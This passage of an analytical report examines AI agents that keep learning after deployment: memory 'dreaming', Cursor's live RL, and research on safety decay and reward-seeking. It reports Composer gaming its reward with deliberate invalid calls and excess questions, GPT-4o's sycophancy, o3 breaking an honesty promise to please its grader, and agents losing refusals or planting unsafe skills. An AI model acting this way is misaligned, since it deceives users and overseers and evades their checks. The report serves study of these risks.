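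In the Pokémon experiment, dreaming fixed one of Claude's false notes. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross Mount Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way drop near the entrance returns the player to the earlier road. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but wrote down that it was east of the mountain, when it was west. When Claude left the building, it therefore noted that it had finished with Mount Moon, and a few steps later it fell down the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west and kept the false note.

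Anthropic then ran dreaming on that folder. Claude compared its notes with the session logs, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it went straight back to the mountain and eventually reached Cerulean City. It never got there with the false note. In that case it went back to the earlier road three times, wrote that it had better stop and, after an automatic message to continue, retreated to an earlier town.

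This is better evidence than the comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because the two continuations started from the same game and differed mainly in the notes. It is still a single incident, and Anthropic knew about the error before testing whether dreaming would fix it. Measuring how often dreaming repairs bad notes and how often it damages good ones would require testing it on many folders. Dreaming also depends on the logs, which can be out of date. The logs could show where the Pokémon Center was, but logs from before a database migration would support using the old price column even though it was no longer correct.

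### A wiki built from 350,000 files

Claude can also use dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages that summarise its knowledge. Anthropic tested this on internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The collection has about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents read files, wrote and corrected wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. Claude then answered 25 questions, and Anthropic scored the answers against a list of criteria.

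With only the wiki to consult, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128. With only a search tool, it met 53%. With both, it met 54% when the wiki was new and 61% when it was complete, about 8 points more than with search alone. There were only 25 questions, so a few answers could account for much of that 8-point gain.

The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, building the wiki would have taken 64 million tokens, and Claude would have to answer 3,200 questions to save that many. This may be worthwhile for a company whose staff search the same files every day.

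Anthropic found a larger benefit on 24 questions about company mergers, most of which required information from several documents. Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. On a third task, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, which contains no useful abstraction by the compression standard discussed earlier.

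In one acquisition task, several agents wrote to the same table of contract terms and overwrote one another's work. The resulting legal brief covered 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude review the failure, rewrite the instructions for building the wiki and build it again. The new instructions gave each contract its own page with a single author and exact quotations, and the next brief covered more of the facts. Claude had changed how it would write later notes, a small instance of editing the update rule. If Claude revised the instructions using the same 57 facts used for grading, the improvement may overstate how well the new instructions would work on another acquisition.

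These document tests measure something narrower than learning from work, because Claude studied files that other people had written and did not have to learn from its own successes and failures on earlier tasks. The database and Pokémon experiments are closer to learning from experience in the usual sense.

### Training on what users do

Cursor's agents learn by changing their weights. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. After releasing a version of the model, Cursor records which suggestions users accept and reject, trains the model on those records and releases the next version. The cycle takes one and a half to two hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

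The reward has to teach the model when to stay silent. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3, a rejected one costs 1 and silence earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

which is positive only if p is above 25%. The developer can choose a different threshold by changing the rewards.

In September 2025 Cursor released a Tab model trained this way. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model learned to withhold suggestions users didn't want, which is useful, but these figures don't show that it got better at writing code.

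Whether a user accepts a suggestion is also an imperfect measure of what they think of it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who reads a suggestion for 12 seconds before accepting it would be recorded as rejecting it.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

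1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates all the model's weights.
4. It runs a set of tests to check that the new version hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The short cycle keeps training on-policy, or nearly so. It also avoids simulating users, which is harder than simulating their computers. In an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they wouldn't use in production. By contrast, GitHub trained its edit-suggestion model with a large reasoning model as the judge, so the reward depends on how the judge rates an edit, not on what a user did with it.

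Cursor ran an A/B test of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users over the same period. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. This is the strongest kind of evidence in these disclosures, because changes in the users or their programming work affect both versions equally.

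The effects are small, however. If 80% of edits remained before the update, about 81.8% remained after it. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 7,300 independent edits per version. That is few for a company of Cursor's size, so the improvement is probably real even though the post gives no error margins. Faster responses may also have made users less likely to complain, so better code may not explain the whole change.

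Unlike keeping a notebook, this kind of learning changes Composer's shared weights in response to everyone's behaviour, but it doesn't teach Composer the layout of one company's database. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Cursor at first discarded any training example in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail the task. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an agent with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4 for attempting the task, but 0 for making an invalid call, because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

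The second exploit was harder to recognise. Composer received rewards and penalties for its edits but no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. This could look like good judgement, because asking is often the right thing to do. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

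Jackson and colleagues argue that live RL makes cheating easier to catch, because users who need working code will object to it. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model. I think this holds for broken commands, since users can see that nothing happened, but it doesn't cover faults they don't notice or behaviour they enjoy.

### When users reward the wrong thing

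OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

In an explanation published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made these changes at the same time, its account doesn't establish how much of the effect came from the ratings.

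OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model did well on the standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

If users approve of 60% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones, training on approval favours flattery, and an A/B test that also counts approval will show a 10-point improvement. Randomly assigning users doesn't help, because the test still measures the approval that training has distorted. Cursor's count of surviving edits is less vulnerable to this problem than a thumbs-up, because bad code tends to cause trouble later. Its count of dissatisfied messages is more vulnerable, since an agent could lower it by sounding confident about code that doesn't work.

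### Disclosures without a comparison

Other companies' claims are harder to assess. jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes on AI, records a claim from an Anthropic talk that the Japanese company Rakuten used Anthropic's memory feature to cut its internal agents' first-pass mistakes by 90%. Without the number of mistakes, the period or the result for agents without memory, a reader can't tell how much of the drop came from learning. According to the same notes, memory helped Fable 5 about three times as much as Opus 4.8 in an internal Anthropic test on the card game *Slay the Spire*. That test has a baseline, but it covers only one game.

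Anthropic's older *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that a memory tool combined with automatic clearing of old material from the context improved performance on long search tasks by 39%, while clearing alone improved it by 29%. If both figures are relative to the same baseline, adding the memory tool to context clearing improved performance by about 8% (1.39/1.29). Clearing the context helps an agent get through a long task but doesn't carry anything over to the next one.

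Some disclosures describe a design but don't measure learning. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how to build an agent that sleeps until an event wakes it, works, saves what happened and sleeps again. Its main performance figure is that Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on a long coding benchmark, which doesn't measure whether either model improves with experience. OpenAI has a memory feature called dreaming, meant to keep a user's information up to date. The figure heeki cites is a fivefold cut in the computation the feature needs.

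Independent measurements are scarce, and those that exist are less favorable. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. This was an experiment, not a deployment, but facts change in real workplaces too.

### Separating learning from everything else

Suppose a company ran an agent on Opus 5 without notes, then moved to Opus 5.5 and switched notes on at the same time. Going by Anthropic's database scores, its average would rise from 0.564 to 0.838. The new model alone would account for 0.091 of that increase, or a third, but a before-and-after comparison would not separate its effect from that of the notes, so the company could attribute the whole gain to either change.

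An agent's success rate can rise because its users change, even if the agent learns nothing. If 50 customers bring easy tasks that the agent completes 90% of the time and 50 bring hard ones that it completes half the time, its success rate is 70%. If half the customers with hard tasks leave, the rate rises to about 77%. The remaining customers may also learn to phrase their requests better, or stop asking for things the agent can't do.

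A seller also decides which results to publish. Anthropic reported cases in which its wiki didn't help, and Cursor voluntarily disclosed two exploits. But outsiders don't know how many other experiments either company ran.

Much of the record needed for better evidence already exists. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that its memory service keeps a permanent version of every change to a memory, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that the log records which agent and session each memory came from. A company could give the same model an agent's memories from day 1, day 30 and day 90 in separate runs on the same new tasks. Any consistent difference in performance would then come from the memories. The company would also need copies of the databases and files that the agent uses, or one run could alter the conditions for the next.

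Replaying tasks can't capture how people respond to an agent, so a company would also need a live trial. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recommends running stateful and stateless copies of an agent side by side and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. The cost should include any "dreaming", in which the agent processes its memories between tasks. If agents share notes, the company should randomise whole teams so that lessons don't reach the comparison group. To detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 tasks in each group, and more if tasks within a team resemble one another.

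To test live RL, Cursor could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for several months, which would show whether the gains from many five-hour updates add up. It would also need a measure that is not part of the reward. Experienced programmers could review a sample of edits without knowing which version wrote them, and might catch faults that users had accepted.

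## Safety tests of agents before and after they learn

Developers usually test an agent's safety before release. They give it harmful requests and count how often it refuses, or put it in risky situations and watch what it does. The results describe the agent with the weights and persistent state it had during the test. An agent whose notebook was empty then may have hundreds of notes six months later, and may behave differently.

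Researchers can check whether learning has made an agent less safe by running the same safety tests before and after it learns. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's own learning leads to unintended, harmful behaviour. Misevolution can happen without an attacker, and it is harder to prevent than damage from ordinary fine-tuning because no developer chooses the data the agent learns from.

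### How a refund becomes a policy

Suppose a customer-service agent saves each conversation with the customer's rating. Customers who received a refund gave five stars, and those who received an explanation of the returns policy gave three. A new customer asks why a parcel is late. The harness retrieves similar conversations in which refunds earned high ratings, so the agent offers a refund that the customer didn't ask for. The customer gives five stars, which strengthens the pattern in memory. The company pays for the refund, but the ratings don't reflect its interests.

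Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so testing only up to round 50 would have missed the problem. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating.

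### Four things that can change

The study covers changes to an agent's memory, weights, tools and workflow, meaning the sequence of model calls that its harness makes.

In a more controlled test of memory, the researchers wrote 40 histories by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each history to seven models as context, followed by a new request. No model behaved unsafely without a history, but with one the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. In one case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. The researchers designed the histories to encourage such mistakes, so the test doesn't measure how often real memories contain bad patterns, only how readily models copy them.

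Memories from ordinary work also reduced safety. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and summarised its strategies. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

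To study the effect of changing the weights, the researchers tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a self-play system that trains on programming exercises it invents. All of them became less safe, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the refund agent's collapse. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks it has failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. This loss resembles the catastrophic forgetting of other skills, since the training rewarded completing tasks and did nothing to preserve refusals.

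The tool tests used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive, then had to unpack another archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of those cases the stored tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. An agent that stores no tools can't reuse a faulty one, so these tests have no meaningful score for the agent before it learns. They show that storing tools can carry an ordinary coding mistake into later tasks, but they don't show that learning makes an agent more careless.

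Agents can also import tools from elsewhere. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects, the most cautious of six models rejected them only 7.3% of the time.

The workflow test used AFlow, which searches for the sequence of model calls that scores best on programming exercises. The winning workflow seemed innocuous, since it just wrote three solutions and chose one. But the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the choosing step favoured detailed answers. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time (0.363³). Attempts at the same request aren't independent, but a step that selects any answer over a refusal will still lower the refusal rate.

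Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They gave the self-trained model extra safety training and added a short instruction in the other cases. For instance, they told agents with memories to treat those memories as references, not rules. The table gives percentages.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from fixing bugs | Refuses malicious requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
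| Hand-written memory | Responds unsafely | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters) | Responds safely | – | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Imported tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refuses malicious projects | – | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow | Refuses malicious requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

The instruction about imported tools helped most, perhaps because it specified exactly what the agent should look for. None of the remedies for memory, weights or workflow restored the original level of safety.

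### Repeating the tests in 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies the same design to 11 newer models. For ten of them, the unsafe rate over the four areas was 10% to 20% without a history and 62% to 80% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was zero in both conditions, so a model doesn't necessarily copy a bad pattern. Small differences between models mean little, because each area had only ten cases and the judge was another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

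Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted bad memories but was unsafe with tools. It reused stored tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut the share of malicious projects it accepted to 3% but didn't change how often it reused tools unsafely. Reminders also had uneven effects on memory. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, while two other models became less safe in sales. Developers therefore can't assume that a reminder that works for one model or task will work for another.

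*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two memory systems described earlier, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. Web agents learned on WebArena and then faced separate safety tests, while household agents learned from harmless chores before receiving harmful instructions. Experience from harmless tasks alone could make the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the stored experience's focus on carrying out tasks. If all of an agent's notes describe completed tasks, it has no examples of refusing.

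Unsafe procedures can also enter a skill library through a malicious request. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 25 sequences of 21 tasks in which malicious tasks alternate with related harmless ones. The last three tasks in each sequence are harmless and run in a new session that keeps only the skill library. Harm can recur only if the agent wrote an unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieved that skill and followed it. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and harm recurred in the new session with 15 of them. Mao and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from skill learning itself, but the six exceptions suggest that the choice of agent and method also matters. They propose checking skills both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them, because a procedure that was acceptable in one task may be dangerous in another.

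An attacker may also plant hostile instructions in stored notes or shared skill files. Li notes that personal agents may trust skill files heavily, and a shared file can reach many agents. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests how agents behave when correct and misleading memories accumulate together. It covers 36 types of risk in seven fields.

### When training changes what a model aims for

An agent can become less safe by picking up a bad habit, but training might also change its goals. In RL, a grader scores the model's outputs. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will behave just like one whose goal is to help users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these goals apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

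They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when users prefer it

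A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The method was checked on three models trained for the purpose: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for each model.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single RL run that included no safety training. In 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed much less. In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

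| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is a problem for safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave well because it believes the test rewards good behaviour. In some transcripts, models reasoned that they should side with users because the test would reward it.

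The o3 result may not apply to all RL. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a small project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is some evidence that RL doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

Training that reinforces success could spread the trait. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Such reasoning then appears in 14% of the successful attempts (0.06/0.42), so reinforcing them will make it more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures and reports that tests on several RL pipelines support it.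 The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. For example, working out what the grader wants can help with both coding and chemistry problems, while a trick for passing one kind of coding test is useless in chemistry. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

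None of this work studied agents learning after deployment. An agent that only takes notes has fixed weights, so RL can't shift its aims in this way. It may still learn from its notes what raters like, as the refund agent did, but an engineer can delete the notes. The findings are more relevant to agents that keep training on users' reactions, such as Cursor's Composer. Those reactions act as the grader, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that users can approve of responses that don't serve their interests. It is an open question whether months of small updates would make such a model more reward-seeking. Researchers could study this by running the test on versions saved along the way.

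### Evidence that learning can make agents safer

Learning can also improve safety if the feedback rewards safe behaviour, as it did for the agent that Fallah and colleagues trained to resist manipulative users. OpenAI researchers obtained broader improvements by using RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and its own training data. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B did better in unfamiliar fields and on general alignment tests, and asking it to play a harmful character was less likely to corrupt it. The gains were much weaker on two other models, possibly because those had less room to improve or needed better training data. These results are good evidence that changing a model's weights doesn't have to make it less safe. But the researchers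 chose the scenarios and rewards to improve safety, whereas a deployed agent learns from whatever its users ask and approve.

Agents have also become somewhat safer without anyone training them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers gave four models the instructions that one agent had rewritten. In 30 attacks on each model, the total number of successes fell from 35 to 24, probably because 34 of the forum's 100 most popular posts were security warnings. Posts praising agents for trusting strangers might have had the opposite effect.

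### Inspecting, retesting and undoing changes

Shao and colleagues recommend logging all the changes an agent makes to itself, testing each change before it takes effect, and keeping earlier versions that have passed safety tests. How well this works depends on where the agent stores what it learns.

| | Readable memory | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | People can read the notes and code | People have to infer changes from behaviour or the model's internal activity |
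| Retesting | Each agent's memory needs its own test | One test can cover every user of the same version |
| Undoing | An engineer can remove one item | Restoring old weights usually removes good changes too |

An agent's memory can be hard to inspect even when it is readable. Agents on Moltbook stored what they learned in notes, logs, Python code, skill files and their core instructions, so an engineer who checked only the notes would have missed much of it. An engineer could also read everything, find a list of strategies for fixing bugs, and have little reason to expect the agent to start writing malicious code.

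Weights are also partly interpretable. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such tools can detect some changes that a transcript doesn't show, but they don't identify a sentence that an engineer could delete.

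Retesting has to include enough tests to find rare failures. If an agent passes all ten tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. A company that releases new weights every five hours would need roughly 1,400 tests a day, which a large company could afford. But if 10,000 customers each have an agent with its own notes, testing every agent once a week would take three million tests. Companies with many such agents will probably have to test a sample of them and check individual notes as the agents write or retrieve them.

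If the log links each memory to its source, an engineer can delete the misleading refund conversation and any rules the agent derived from it, then repeat the tests. Without those links, the engineer would have to restore the memory from round 50 and lose any useful lessons the agent had learned since. Neither method recovers refunds already paid. A company can limit those losses by having a person approve large refunds, and Shao and colleagues recommend human approval for high-stakes actions in general.
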